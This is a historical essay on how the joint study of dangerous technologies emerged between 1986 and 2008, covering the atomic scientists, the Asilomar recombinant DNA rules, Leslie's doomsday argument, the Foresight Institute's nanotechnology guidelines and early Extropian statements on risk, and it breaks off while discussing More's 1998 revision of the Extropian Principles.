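# How the joint study of dangerous technologies began, 1986 to 2008

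## Dangerous technologies before the late 1990s

Existential risk studies is a small academic field whose members study what could destroy humanity or permanently diminish it, and what anyone can do about it. It took shape roughly between 1986 and 2008, when a few engineers, philosophers and technology enthusiasts began to treat nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and engineered disease as parts of one problem. People had already worried about several of these dangers, some of them for decades, but mostly one at a time.

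Nanotechnology here means molecular nanotechnology, the proposed ability to build things of any size while choosing where every atom goes. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A technology is dual use if people can use it for both good and harm.

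Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, trace the joint study of dangerous technologies largely to transhumanism. Transhumanists wanted longer lives, better minds and eventually descendants whose capacities would far exceed ours, and the technologies that might deliver all this are dual use. Gene editing might halt ageing, but it might also help a malicious person make an unusually dangerous pathogen. A superintelligent machine, one that far exceeds the best human minds, might do enormous good or might kill everyone. People without such hopes can respond to these dangers by leaving the technologies alone, but transhumanists could not do that without giving up their goal, so they needed a serious study of how to develop the technologies safely. On this account, they were looking at the benefits in the late 1990s when "the potential harms gradually, and frightfully,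 came into focus".

Anyone who wants a dangerous technology needs to know how to develop it safely, even a transhumanist who has known about the dangers since childhood. The claim that attention to the benefits came first and led people to notice the harms is a separate, historical one. It can be settled only from the documents of the people involved, because it depends on what they read, wrote and feared, and in which years.

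SJ Beard also co-wrote the rival account, *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023), which places the "true foundation" of the subject with scientists and philosophers at work during and shortly after the Second World War. In this account the harm came first, since physicists had helped to build a weapon that destroyed two cities. The two histories conflict less than they seem to. Beard and Torres also include the atomic scientists, but as prehistory, and date the unified field from Bostrom's 2002 paper. Beard and Bronson grant that many of the later research centres grew out of a belief that humanity needed transformative technologies and had to find out how to develop them safely. The accounts still differ on how much the later researchers owed to the earlier ones, and on whether enthusiasm for technology was what led people to the subject.

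### The atomic scientists

In 1942 a University of Chicago team working on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, achieved the first controlled nuclear chain reaction. Some of its members then left for Los Alamos and other laboratories to develop the weapon. Many of those who stayed began to organise, and they helped to advance the Franck report of June 1945, which warned of a dangerous and costly arms race and argued against a surprise nuclear attack on Japan. Four months after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the same group published the first issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

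Many of them also helped to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which was based in Washington to be near policymakers, while the *Bulletin* stayed in Chicago and tried to educate the public. The *Bulletin*'s Doomsday Clock first appeared on its cover in 1947, set at seven minutes to midnight. After the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, the editor moved the clock to three minutes to midnight according to Beard and Bronson, or five minutes according to Beard and Torres.

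The idea that nuclear weapons might cause human extinction developed in stages. Scientists involved in the first tests wondered whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere, but soon dismissed the idea. Fallout was a more persistent concern. Hermann Muller, who had discovered that radiation can cause genetic mutations, drew attention to it, and in 1955 he joined Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others in signing the Russell-Einstein manifesto. Its signatories warned that "a war with H-bombs might possibly put an end to the human race". Two years later, Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, started the Pugwash Conferences, which gave scientists on both sides of the Cold War a way to communicate. Beard and Bronson credit Pugwash with laying groundwork for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Biological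 Weapons Convention of 1972.

As the last of those treaties shows, people who had organised against the bomb did sometimes consider other dangers, but they considered them one at a time. The *Bulletin* did not formally count climate change in setting the Clock until 2007. Beard and Torres say such scientists usually traced a single chain from a cause to a catastrophe. In nuclear winter, for example, war starts firestorms, the fires put soot into the stratosphere, the soot blocks sunlight, and crops fail. The astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues modelled that chain in the early 1980s, but nothing in it would lead anyone to think about gene splicing. Critics found the modelling primitive even then, though Sagan's campaign had real influence on arms control.

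Hopes of what the bomb would do for humanity did not lead these people to think about the danger either. If they founded the subject, the order of events that Beard and Torres propose is wrong for them.

### Asilomar and the rules for recombinant DNA

Biologists came much closer to that order about 25 years earlier. Researchers make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA molecules from different organisms and splicing the pieces together. By 1972 they could do this with almost any DNA and have bacteria copy the result in huge numbers. In a 2009 talk, *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing*, Lewis recalls that scientists immediately saw the promise for biology and medicine, and that some of them also objected right away.

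According to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982), a briefing for the US Congress, participants at a 1973 research conference voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences about possible hazards of recombinant DNA research. The academy appointed a committee, which in 1974 asked scientists to postpone certain experiments, asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH, the main American funder of the research) to set up an advisory committee to write rules, and called for an international conference on the whole question.

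The pause covered only some experiments. It arose from fears that a spliced virus might become more virulent, that bacteria might gain resistance to antibiotics, or that genes from a cancer-causing virus might multiply inside bacteria living in the human gut. The last fear had some basis because *E. coli*, the bacterium most laboratories used, lives there.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide whether the pause should end. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, report that they agreed most of the work should go ahead behind suitable barriers. (The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* has the meeting endorsing the moratorium, which is close to the reverse.)

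The principle was that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk. For biological containment, researchers would use bacteria whose growth needs could not be met in the wild, and would carry genes into them with plasmids or viruses that could grow only in those hosts. The rest of the containment relied on laboratory rooms, equipment and working practices, which were set at four levels.

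- Minimal risk called for laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, and prompt disinfection.
- Low risk added a ban on pipetting by mouth, access for laboratory staff only, and safety cabinets for anything likely to produce aerosols.
- Moderate risk added gloves, negative air pressure, and hosts with an appreciably impaired capacity to multiply outside the laboratory.
- High risk meant airlocks, showers on the way out and the incineration of exhaust air from the cabinets.

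An experiment that joined DNA from microbes known to swap genes in nature could go ahead at the minimal grade of containment. Random fragments of DNA from warm-blooded animals, which might contain unknown viruses, needed the moderate grade and weakened hosts. Three kinds of work had to wait: cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of any culture that could make a harmful product. Berg and colleagues expected some of these rules to prove too strict. They wanted to start with high standards and loosen or tighten them as people learned more.

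Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, issued the resulting Guidelines on 23 June 1976. They bound only researchers funded by NIH, although other federal agencies adopted them and most companies chose to comply. Fredrickson concedes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that within six months they clearly needed revision. The molecular biologists who drafted them had taken too little advice from experts on infection, who knew how unlikely *E. coli* K-12, the common laboratory strain, was to become an epidemic pathogen. NIH had also included no procedure for changing the rules, so they stayed almost the same for two and a half years. During that time, members of Congress introduced a dozen bills to regulate the research, none of which passed.

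The first revision of the NIH Guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979, according to Fredrickson. It exempted many experiments, lowered the containment required for others and set a procedure for further changes, which NIH then used often. Johnson records that in January 1980 NIH eased the physical containment for some experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80 per cent of studies. It eased more requirements that November and exempted K-12 work altogether in July 1981. David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organisers, and a colleague proposed turning the Guidelines into a voluntary code. The advisory committee preferred a version that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding, and approved it by 17 to 3 in February 1982.

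Lewis found no documented harm to public health from recombinant DNA in the 34 years after Asilomar, and concluded that the scientists who had thought the risk slight were right. This seems fair, since a lack of accidents after the rules were lifted is better evidence of safety than a lack of accidents while they were in force. But it doesn't show that the pause was a mistake, because nobody had this data in 1974. Fredrickson, who had seen the overreaction firsthand, still held that uncertainty of risk is "a compelling reason for caution".

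These people wanted a technology, saw its dangers while pursuing it and asked how to proceed safely. Their concern did not depend on a wish to transcend human biology. But their inquiry was narrow. The Asilomar organisers deliberately kept to laboratory safety and left out biological warfare, gene therapy and the patenting of genes; Lewis thinks this is why the meeting succeeded. In June 1982 the NIH committee declined to add a ban on using recombinant DNA for biological weapons to the Guidelines, reasoning that the 1972 convention already covered it. No one had the job of studying both the accidents that the committee dealt with and the deliberate misuse that the treaty covered, let alone nuclear war as well.

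### John Leslie and the doomsday argument

Individual writers had been more willing than scientific bodies to cover many causes of catastrophe together. Isaac Asimov, a biochemist better known for his science fiction, published *A Choice of Catastrophes* in 1979, and both histories that Beard co-wrote count it as the first book-length survey of its kind outside fiction. Leslie (1996) covered the subject again in *The End of the World*, taking a philosopher's approach and including probabilities.

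John Leslie begins the long list of risks in his book with familiar ones, among them nuclear, biological and chemical war, the loss of the ozone layer, the greenhouse effect and disease. He then adds asteroids, supernovae and volcanoes, followed by man-made dangers that few people had considered: genetic engineering, nanotechnology, computers, and physics experiments that might set off a change in the structure of space that would destroy everything. In *The end is nigh* (1996), an article published the month before the book, he mentions "grey goo", the scenario in which runaway self-copying machines consume the living world. The engineer Eric Drexler had described that danger to the public ten years earlier in *Engines of Creation*. Leslie thought it was two or three centuries away and worried more about ordinary computers, which already helped to control nuclear weapons.

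Leslie was not a transhumanist. He doubted that even clever computers would ever be conscious, and he was alarmed that several people working on artificial intelligence thought it might be good if machines replaced all of us. In his article, he presented such hopes as another threat. So by 1996 one book covered nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and engineered disease, and its author had not started from their benefits. But Leslie did not ask how to develop these technologies safely for their possible benefits, which is the question Beard and Torres put at the centre of the field.

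Leslie's estimates vary slightly. In the article he puts the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5 per cent on the ordinary evidence, a figure he calls a "guesstimate", and at 40 per cent once he includes the doomsday argument. In the book he gives humanity perhaps a 70 per cent chance of lasting that long. *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996) is a review of the book in Times Higher Education by Ronald Bracewell, an electrical engineer at Stanford. Bracewell complained that Leslie assesses each risk and then just states what he feels inclined to say, when standard actuarial methods would have let him combine the separate dangers year by year.

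The doomsday argument, which raised Leslie's estimate from 5 per cent to 40, is an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The cosmologist Brandon Carter discovered it in the early 1980s, and the astrophysicist Richard Gott later found it independently. Bostrom explains it with urns in an early paper, *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*. In his example, one urn holds ten numbered balls, another holds a million, and a coin toss decides which urn you draw from. You draw ball number seven. The chance of drawing that ball is one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one, so the odds are now 100,000 to 1 that you have the small urn.

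Now put people in place of the balls. Suppose that only two futures are possible. In the short one, 200 billion humans will ever live; in the long one, 100 trillion. Suppose too that before considering your own place in the sequence you think them equally likely. About 100 billion people have been born so far (*Solving the Doomsday argument*, a later essay, uses the figure 108.5 billion), so that is roughly your birth rank. If you may regard yourself as a random draw from everyone who will ever live, the chance of having exactly that rank is 1 in 200 billion if the future is short and 1 in 100 trillion if it is long. The first chance is 500 times the second. Hence:

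P(short future, given your rank) = (½ × 1/200 billion) ÷ (½ × 1/200 billion + ½ × 1/100 trillion) = 500/501, or about 99.8 per cent.

Even odds have become near certainty, and on no evidence about bombs or viruses at all.

This argument shows less than it may seem to. Even the short future has 100 billion more births, which would take over seven centuries at about 130 million a year. The argument also only multiplies the initial odds of the short future by 500, so a starting probability of 5 per cent rises to 96 per cent, but one in a thousand rises to about a third. The ordinary evidence about actual dangers therefore still matters a good deal. Nor does the argument have to be limited to two futures. In *The Doomsday argument*, an internet post, Bostrom replied to someone who raised this point that one must then give a prior probability to every possible total number of births, after which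 the calculation is ordinary Bayesian statistics.

Leslie did not apply the argument at full strength. A move from 5 to 40 per cent multiplies the odds by about 13, and the article contains no calculation that ends at 40. His own illustration implies a much larger increase. He says that roughly one in ten of all the humans born so far is alive today, whereas if the race survived for many more centuries or spread through the galaxy, perhaps only one in 10,000 would have lived when we did. That is a factor of 1,000, which would turn 5 per cent into 98.

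Bostrom took the argument seriously and defended it against some of its critics, but he pointed out that comparing the human race to an urn requires conditions that we may not meet. One is that there are no outsiders, such as members of other civilisations. Imagine a universe with a million civilisations that each end after 200 billion members and a million that each reach 100 trillion. Every civilisation has exactly one member whose birth rank is 100 billion. Someone who knows only that she holds that rank in her own civilisation is as likely to be in a short-lived one as in a long-lived one, so she learns nothing from her rank about which kind she is in. An early rank is rarer among the members of a long-lived civilisation, but a randomly chosen person is more likely to belong to a long-lived one, and the two effects cancel. The factor of 500 applies in full only if humans are the whole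 population from which each of us counts as a random draw, and nobody knows whether they are.

It is also unclear whether the tally of humans should include earlier hominids, or descendants who have altered themselves beyond recognition. The answer changes both the birth rank and the totals. The essay *Reference Classes in the Doomsday Argument* quotes Bostrom calling this reference class problem unsolved and "a serious one for the doomsayer".

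Other critics reject the starting point. Some hold that the mere fact of one's existence favours hypotheses on which more people exist. On that view, the long future begins with 500 times the weight of the short one, one's birth rank cancels that factor, and the odds return to evens. *Solving the Doomsday argument* argues that the argument works under one assumption about how to sample observers and fails under the other. *Apocalypse not just now*, a review of Leslie in the London Review of Books, called the argument a "probabilistic illusion". The safest reading is that the rough figure of 5 per cent had some basis, but the step to 40 per cent rested on assumptions that philosophers still dispute.

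By the summer of 1997 the argument had nevertheless reached the mailing list of the Extropians, an early transhumanist group. A message of 14 July headed *Re: The Doomsday argument* used the urn example, gave the birth rank of sixty billion that Bostrom was using at the time, and named Carter and Leslie. Some of the people whom Beard and Torres have in mind were therefore debating human extinction at about the time when the harms are supposed to have been gradually becoming clear, in terms they had taken from a philosopher with no stake in their programme. This makes it harder to believe that they found the dangers only by looking at the benefits, although one mailing-list thread cannot show what first made any of them afraid.

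## The Foresight Institute and its safety rules for nanotechnology

In 1986 the American engineer Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, and he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in California to prepare people for the technology in the book. Drexler wrote about the assembler, a proposed machine of molecular size that would pick up molecules and bond them wherever its program directed. One assembler could never make anything big enough to see, so he proposed that assemblers first build more assemblers. If a machine copies itself and every copy does the same, there are more than a trillion machines after forty rounds, and a trillion machines might build a rocket engine for little more than the price of the raw materials. Engineers call a machine that copies itself a replicator. The best-known danger of nanotechnology is that this doubling could happen outside anyone's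 control.

Drexler used the middle part of the book to describe benefits, including abundance, space travel, medicine and long life, and turned to the dangers only in the last part. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote his warning that artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than solar cells "could out-compete real plants, crowding the biosphere with an inedible foliage". In the same chapter, "Engines of Destruction", he imagined artificial bacteria that could destroy the living world within days. He considered thinking machines a comparable threat. He also worried about governments as well as accidents, because a state with replicators could arm itself very fast, and a state with capable artificial intelligence might no longer need its people.

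In the next chapter, "Strategies and Survival", Drexler concluded that nobody could stop the technology. If one scientist held back, others would do the work, and a country that banned it would let other countries take the lead. A worldwide agreement would need inspectors who could find very small laboratories. So he looked for ways to live with replicators.

One safeguard was the sealed assembler lab, a tiny container in which a researcher could build anything. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter from a later book on the subject, explains why this might work. To a machine a thousandth of a millimetre across, a wall one centimetre thick is like a wall several kilometres thick to a person, and a spark of static electricity can incinerate the machine.

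Containment does not stop people who want to release a replicator, so Drexler also proposed active shields, large numbers of defensive machines, modelled on white blood cells, that would find and destroy dangerous replicators. The shields would have to be in place beforehand, because a replicator that doubles every few hours leaves little time to design a defence. The idea made even some sympathetic readers uneasy. A contributor to Nanotechnology Now (2004) called active shields "seemingly suicidal" and proposed a different swarm of machines, while admitting that this was also insane in its own way.

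Drexler's fears about nanotechnology predated his book. Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, repeats the journalist Ed Regis's account that Drexler at first kept quiet about nanotechnology because he feared where it might lead, and changed his mind when he realised that other people would think of it too. The institute dates his first thoughts about nanotechnology's impact to the late 1970s. Even earlier, in a 1972 lecture that Freitas and Merkle quote, the physicist Freeman Dyson imagined self-reproducing machines that could build cities and raise chickens. He said that using them unwisely would rapidly lead to ecological disaster, but that wise use would quickly relieve humanity's economic difficulties.

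Beard and Torres propose that the harms came into focus in the late 1990s, which is at least a decade too late for this group. The story about Drexler's silence rests on later recollection, but the 1986 chapters were written at the time. The other half of their proposal fits Drexler well. He wanted the technology, so he asked how people could develop it safely.

### How the institute wrote its rules

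Members of the institute talked about safety rules for more than ten years before anyone drafted a set. On 19-21 February 1999 the institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a related research foundation, held a workshop in Monterey, California, a few miles from Asilomar. The Foresight Institute lists twelve participants, including Drexler, Peterson and Glenn Reynolds, the law professor who later wrote about Drexler's silence. Ralph Merkle had helped to invent public-key cryptography in the 1970s, which may explain why encryption is so prominent in the resulting rules. Neil Jacobstein chaired the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing and did most of the later rewriting. The other seven were Mark Miller, Tanya Jones, Greg Burch, James Bennett, Pat Parker, Ed Niehaus and Philippe Van Nedervelde.

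The draft was discussed further in May and November 1999, and Merkle attached it to his testimony to Congress that June. In a January 2000 talk, *Nanotechnology and molecular manufacturing*, Jacobstein explained that the group wanted researchers to regulate themselves before governments did, as he believed biologists had done. He expected the technology to arrive between 2010 and 2020, and feared that a government which suddenly noticed the risks would regulate without thinking it through.

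The participants were still debating whether the draft was ready for a wide readership when Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published an alarming and much-discussed essay on self-replicating technologies in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. Robert Freitas then reviewed the draft critically, and Merkle and Jacobstein revised it. In May Jacobstein led a workshop session on version 3.6. Joy, whom the institute had invited, suggested among other things that developers be required to carry insurance. *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), the institute's press release of 14 June, announced the first public version, 3.7. By then, Joy's proposed requirement had become a possible discount on insurance for developers who followed the guidelines.

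The Guidelines therefore owed their existence to nobody's alarm in 2000, although Joy's essay probably hurried them into print.

### The safeguards

The guidelines state one requirement without qualification: "Artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment." The technical safeguards are different ways of meeting it. Much of the rest is milder, and even evolution among replicators is only "discouraged".

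The simplest safeguard is to make the replicator depend on a fuel or ingredient that does not exist in nature, which the drafters call an artificial vitamin. Operators supply it in the laboratory. If each new machine needs one unit and an escaped machine carries three spare units, it can give rise to only three more machines. The Asilomar organisers had applied the same principle to bacteria. The safeguard fails if nature turns out to contain a substitute, or if someone supplies the vitamin on purpose.

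A second method is control by broadcast. A transmitter sends the instructions for building a copy step by step, and the machine does not carry them itself, so copying stops when the signal stops. An escaped machine might still have working arms, but it would have no building instructions. Somebody else could set up a transmitter, so in later versions of the idea the operator encrypts the signal. The drafters also wanted control signals to run through the whole device, so that a piece that broke off would not work by itself.

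A termination date makes a device stop working at a set time, and any copies that inherit the date stop at the same time. The date limits how long the copying lasts, but not how many machines are made before then. If the machines doubled in number every hour, one would become nearly 17 million in a day. Reynolds mentions a limit on the number of generations, which can help limit their number. If each machine may make two copies, and the tenth generation may make none, a single machine can have at most 2,046 descendants.

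Replicating systems should also keep audit trails, which are records of what copied what. Investigators could use these records to trace a runaway machine to its maker, though not to stop it, and courts and insurers would need to know who the maker was.

A copying error could remove any of these limits. Among billions of machines, one might lose its termination date or its need for the vitamin. Its descendants would inherit the change and, through natural selection, soon outnumber the others. To prevent this, the drafters asked that any device carrying its own blueprint store it encrypted, so that any copying error would scramble the whole blueprint.

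Suppose, for example, that a machine's blueprint is the six digits 3 1 4 1 5 9, and each digit specifies one part. Suppose first that the machine stores the blueprint openly and miscopies the third digit, which gives 3 1 5 1 5 9. Five of the six parts are still right, so the new machine may well work, and in rare cases it will work better than the original.

Now suppose the machine stores the blueprint in code, as 4 2 5 2 6 0. To read it, the machine adds up the stored digits, adds the total to each digit, and keeps only the last digit of each answer. The total is 19, so the six answers are 23, 21, 24, 21, 25 and 19, and their last digits give back 3 1 4 1 5 9. If the copier again gets the third digit wrong by one, the stored version becomes 4 2 6 2 6 0. The total is then 20, and the blueprint decodes to 4 2 6 2 6 0, so a single copying error makes all six parts wrong.

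A proper cipher would also make the damage unpredictable, so each copying error would effectively produce a random blueprint. There are a million possible six-digit blueprints. If a hundred of them describe a working machine, an error has one chance in 10,000 of producing one of those, and with a blueprint of realistic length the chance would be negligible. Natural selection needs machines that differ slightly from their parents and still work, and this scheme would produce practically none.

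The choice of cipher matters because with some common ciphers, a single wrong digit in storage produces a single wrong digit after decoding, so evolution could go on as before. Encryption also does not stop a machine from copying itself perfectly, or a person with the key from changing the design. Dyson still found encryption the most interesting idea in the Guidelines. Viruses hijack the machinery of living cells, and he wondered whether cells had evolved their own encryption in response.

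Freitas and Merkle believed that broadcast control and the vitamin together would remove almost any possibility of replication outside a controlled setting, and that enough extra layers could make a malfunction as unlikely as anyone wished. If three safeguards each fail once in a thousand times and their failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a billion times. But a mistake in the underlying design, or a thief with the plans, could defeat all three at once. Reynolds thought that built-in protections would probably prevent accidents but could do no more than help against abuse, which he considered the real problem.

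### Self-regulation and the argument against bans

The institute modeled its policy on the NIH Guidelines on recombinant DNA. It argued that those guidelines had worked, and that even privately funded researchers kept submitting their plans for review voluntarily. Nanotechnologists would adopt rules of their own. Developers who complied might get cheaper insurance, and those who refused should, if possible, have worse access to patents, technology and markets. The drafters wanted finished products to be available to everyone unless they threatened global security, but the means of making them would go only to responsible people who had agreed to the rules.

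This precedent supports the institute less than it supposed. NIH could make obedience a condition of its grants, and the Foresight Institute had no comparable hold over anyone. Jim Von Ehr seems to have noticed the gap. He ran Zyvex, the first company to support the Guidelines, and he wanted funding agencies, even military ones, to demand a pledge of adherence before they paid for advanced work. (Zyvex employed both Merkle and Freitas, so its support was hardly an outside verdict.)

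The participants took no collective position on treaties and acknowledged reasonable arguments on both sides. But they argued that while a 100 per cent effective ban could in theory avoid the risks, a 99.99 per cent effective ban would lead to development and deployment by the 0.01 per cent who ignored it. People have repeated this argument against a ban in various forms ever since.

Reynolds changed the figure to 99.999 per cent and added three practical problems. A narrow ban would leave most of the relevant research legal, while a broad one would cover chip-making and much of biotechnology. Researchers could easily hide the work, because they needed only computers and microscopes that some laboratories built for themselves. Requiring officials to approve every borderline project in advance would slow down honest research without catching the rest. His main objection was that rogue states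 that evaded the ban would have a monopoly, leaving everyone else without the means to defend themselves.

The percentage alone does not support the conclusion. Suppose a ban stops all but one of the 10,000 projects that would otherwise exist. The outcome depends on whether the remaining project is a student's hobby or a large state programme, and on whether it can succeed without the published research, suppliers and trained staff that a legal industry would have provided. The ban might also delay that project by decades.

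Even when the evader succeeds, the ban may have reduced the danger. Suppose each of the 10,000 legal projects has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and defences built with the same technology would stop nine catastrophes out of ten. The expected number of catastrophes is then 0.1. Suppose also that, under the ban, the one evader is a hundred times as dangerous as an ordinary project and faces no defences. The expected number is then 0.01. With these figures, the ban increases the danger only if the evader has more than a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe. Other figures would support the institute's argument, but neither the institute nor Reynolds gave any figures.

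The institute's position was also inconsistent. If one evader in 10,000 can defeat a ban, one can also defeat a voluntary code, since a replicator built in breach of the code would be just as dangerous. Yet the institute accepted imperfect enforcement of its own rules, and thought that unpredictable inspections and swift penalties might deter enough people to be worthwhile. Freitas and Merkle wanted national and international laws against every replicator that was not inherently safe, although they expected that some individuals and rogue states might break them.

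The best reply to this is that a code lets law-abiding countries keep the technology and prepare countermeasures against anyone who cheats, whereas a complete ban does not. But the case against bans then depends on whether something like active shields would work. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, conceded that skilled attackers could turn an artificial immune system against itself, as happens in autoimmune disease, but thought it would still be worth building, just as the natural one is worth having.

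He also compared two actual treaties. The Soviet Union and others had signed the ban on biological weapons, but in Jacobstein's words it "was being violated on a massive scale even before the ink was dry". Agreements on nuclear weapons had partly worked for decades, but bomb materials are scarce, whereas a mature nanotechnology could run on carbon, which is everywhere. This comparison gave him a better reason than the percentage to expect a ban on nanotechnology to do badly, and it allows for the partial success that the original argument had ignored.

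### Later versions and the critics

The institute revised the Guidelines several times, and the texts of 2000, 2004 and 2006 differ in substance as well as wording.

| | Version 3.7 (2000) | Version 4 (2004) | Draft version 6 (2006) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Principles and design rules | Scorecards on which users mark themselves from 0 to 5 | Scorecards, with a longer discussion of policy |
| Replicators | Permitted if they cannot copy themselves in nature | Unnecessary for manufacturing; only in approved and controlled circumstances | No autonomous ones in manufacturing; controlled ones possible for medicine, monitoring and security |
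| A 99.99 per cent ban | "Would" lead to deployment by evaders | "Could" do so | "Could" do so, with two treaties as evidence |
| Arms treaties | Covering nanotechnology might put countries that obey at a disadvantage | Wrong for the technology itself, perhaps right for particular weapons | Much the same, in more cautious words |

The largest change came in 2004. Drexler and Chris Phoenix had argued in a paper that manufacturers could do without replicators. Very small machines in a factory would each do one job, and larger machines would join the resulting parts into bigger ones. The Foresight Institute compared a machine removed from such a factory to a light bulb taken out of its socket. If manufacturers don't need replicators, encrypted blueprints and artificial vitamins matter only for unusual projects and for defence against people who build replicators anyway.

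Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, said he had already described simpler factories of this kind in a technical book of 1992. He blamed a misreading of *Engines of Creation* for the popular fear of tiny robots that would eat the world, and wrote that this fear had made molecular manufacturing a "taboo subject for a decade" in the United States. This complaint is partly fair, since even in 1986 he had said that sensible designs would need specially prepared materials. But Drexler and his institute also helped keep attention on replicators. The 1986 book described self-copying assemblers and warned about them, and the rules his institute published eight years after the technical book were still largely about replicators.

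Martine Rothblatt, an entrepreneur and lawyer, made a related complaint about the 2006 version. Lewis (2009) quotes her remark that it seemed to treat self-replication as unnecessary and unlikely, but devoted nearly half of its guidelines to the subject. She proposed a treaty giving one international organisation the exclusive right to make replicators. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that any immune system strong enough to stop hostile replicators would itself need replicators, which the 2004 revision had tried to make unnecessary.

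Lewis himself objected, more basically, that nobody in nanotechnology was waiting for rules about escaped replicators, because nobody could build one. The biologists at Asilomar already had a working technique and had paused certain experiments, so they needed rules before they could go on. In 2009 Lewis thought that replicators were still decades away. Many scientists doubted that they were possible in the form Drexler had described. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, names the chemist Richard Smalley, the physicist Richard Jones and the Royal Society among Drexler's critics, and reports his answer that they had misunderstood him. The matter was open to discussion even inside the institute. In *Technical Considerations in the Foresight Guidelines for Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein planned to ask whether there was justification for the claim in the Guidelines that self-replicating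 assemblers were feasible in theory.

Reynolds's case for early discussion did not depend on when nanotechnology would arrive. He wrote that Congress tends to discover a technology through sensational news stories and then legislate in haste, and that careful thought prepared in advance would act as an inoculation. This is a fair defence of the discussion, but a weaker one of the detailed design rules, which were written without a working device to test them on.

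Dyson thought that the Guidelines might be "a bit too cautious", but this did not trouble him much, because people could relax them with experience, as NIH had relaxed its rules. The comparison is slightly awkward because biologists relaxed their rules after years of work with real bacteria, and nanotechnologists had no such experience. The institute revised its own rules in 2004 largely because of a theoretical paper.

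The charge that voluntary rules bind only the people who least need them is harder to answer. Reynolds pointed out that when a field shares a professional ethic, many people in it may notice misconduct that officials would miss, and that people often follow such norms where the law cannot reach them. But the 2004 scorecards relied on developers, companies and regulators to grade themselves, and the institute said that precise scoring was not yet necessary. Insurance discounts also could not work until insurers had machines to insure. The drafters considered the Guidelines provisional, and from 2000 on they said that the text should eventually become specific enough to support a legally enforceable framework with laboratory certificates, inspections and penalties. Jacobstein wrote in 2006 that people had found even the voluntary version hard to accept because it discussed long-term risks and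 the possible regulation of industry so openly.

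## Transhumanist organisations and their changing statements on risk

While the Foresight Institute prepared people for a single technology, the Extropians wanted almost every technology that might help people live longer, think better and leave the Earth. Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of their magazine, *Extropy*, in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, according to Nick Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought*. The name plays on entropy, the tendency of things to run down. More, who came to California from Britain, changed his surname from O'Connor because he wanted "always to improve, never to be static".

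More's later essay *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* quotes the definition he wrote in 1990. Under this definition, transhumanists want to use science and technology to continue and speed up the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form and limits. Like most definitions of movements, it does not mention the movement's dangers.

The Extropy Institute called itself a "networking ideas exchange", and in the mid-1990s most of the exchange took place on its mailing list. Bostrom remembers that the messages varied in quality, "putting it mildly", but thinks the best were well ahead of anything in print. Regulars included Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden, and Robin Hanson, who later became an economist.

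Some of these people later worked on risk. Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, names Bostrom, Sandberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky as members and calls Eric Drexler an Extropian too. Bostrom founded an institute at Oxford that studied threats to humanity, and hired both Sandberg and Drexler. Yudkowsky became known for his warnings about artificial intelligence. But a list like this is drawn from people who became well known, so it leaves out the subscribers who took no further interest in risk. Drexler had also published his warnings two years before the first issue of *Extropy*, so his concern cannot have come from the group.

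### The Extropian Principles, 1992 to 2003

More set out the group's values in the Extropian Principles and revised them for over a decade, so comparing versions can show whether their emphasis changed. In the opening of the August 1992 version, which the Lifeboat Foundation has reposted, More calls for "personal power", an unlimited lifespan and "infinite existence", and mentions no dangers.

In July 1996 More sent the mailing list version 2.6 of *The Extropian Principles* (More 1996), which he had finished that January. Its five principles were Boundless Expansion, Self-Transformation, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology and Spontaneous Order. More wrote that Extropians should acknowledge problems but not let them dominate their thinking. He attacked "apocalyptic environmentalism which hallucinates catastrophe" and accused its supporters of trying to strangle human evolution. His one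 concession to danger was to favour "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", and in the same sentence he promised neither to stifle progress nor to cringe before the unfamiliar. He gave no example of what might go wrong.

Version 2.6 of Max More's *Extropian Principles* ended with a list of ten books to read first. The list included *Engines of Creation*, so his readers could easily have found its warnings about replicators.

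More rewrote the Extropian Principles in the autumn of 1998. In a message of 4 September titled *Extropian Principles 3.0*, More (1998) asked the list for comments on a draft and explained that he wanted to tone down the style a little "so that it feels more sober". In a second message about version 3.0, on 21 October, he reported that he had replaced Spontaneous Order, a principle about free markets, with one called Open Society.

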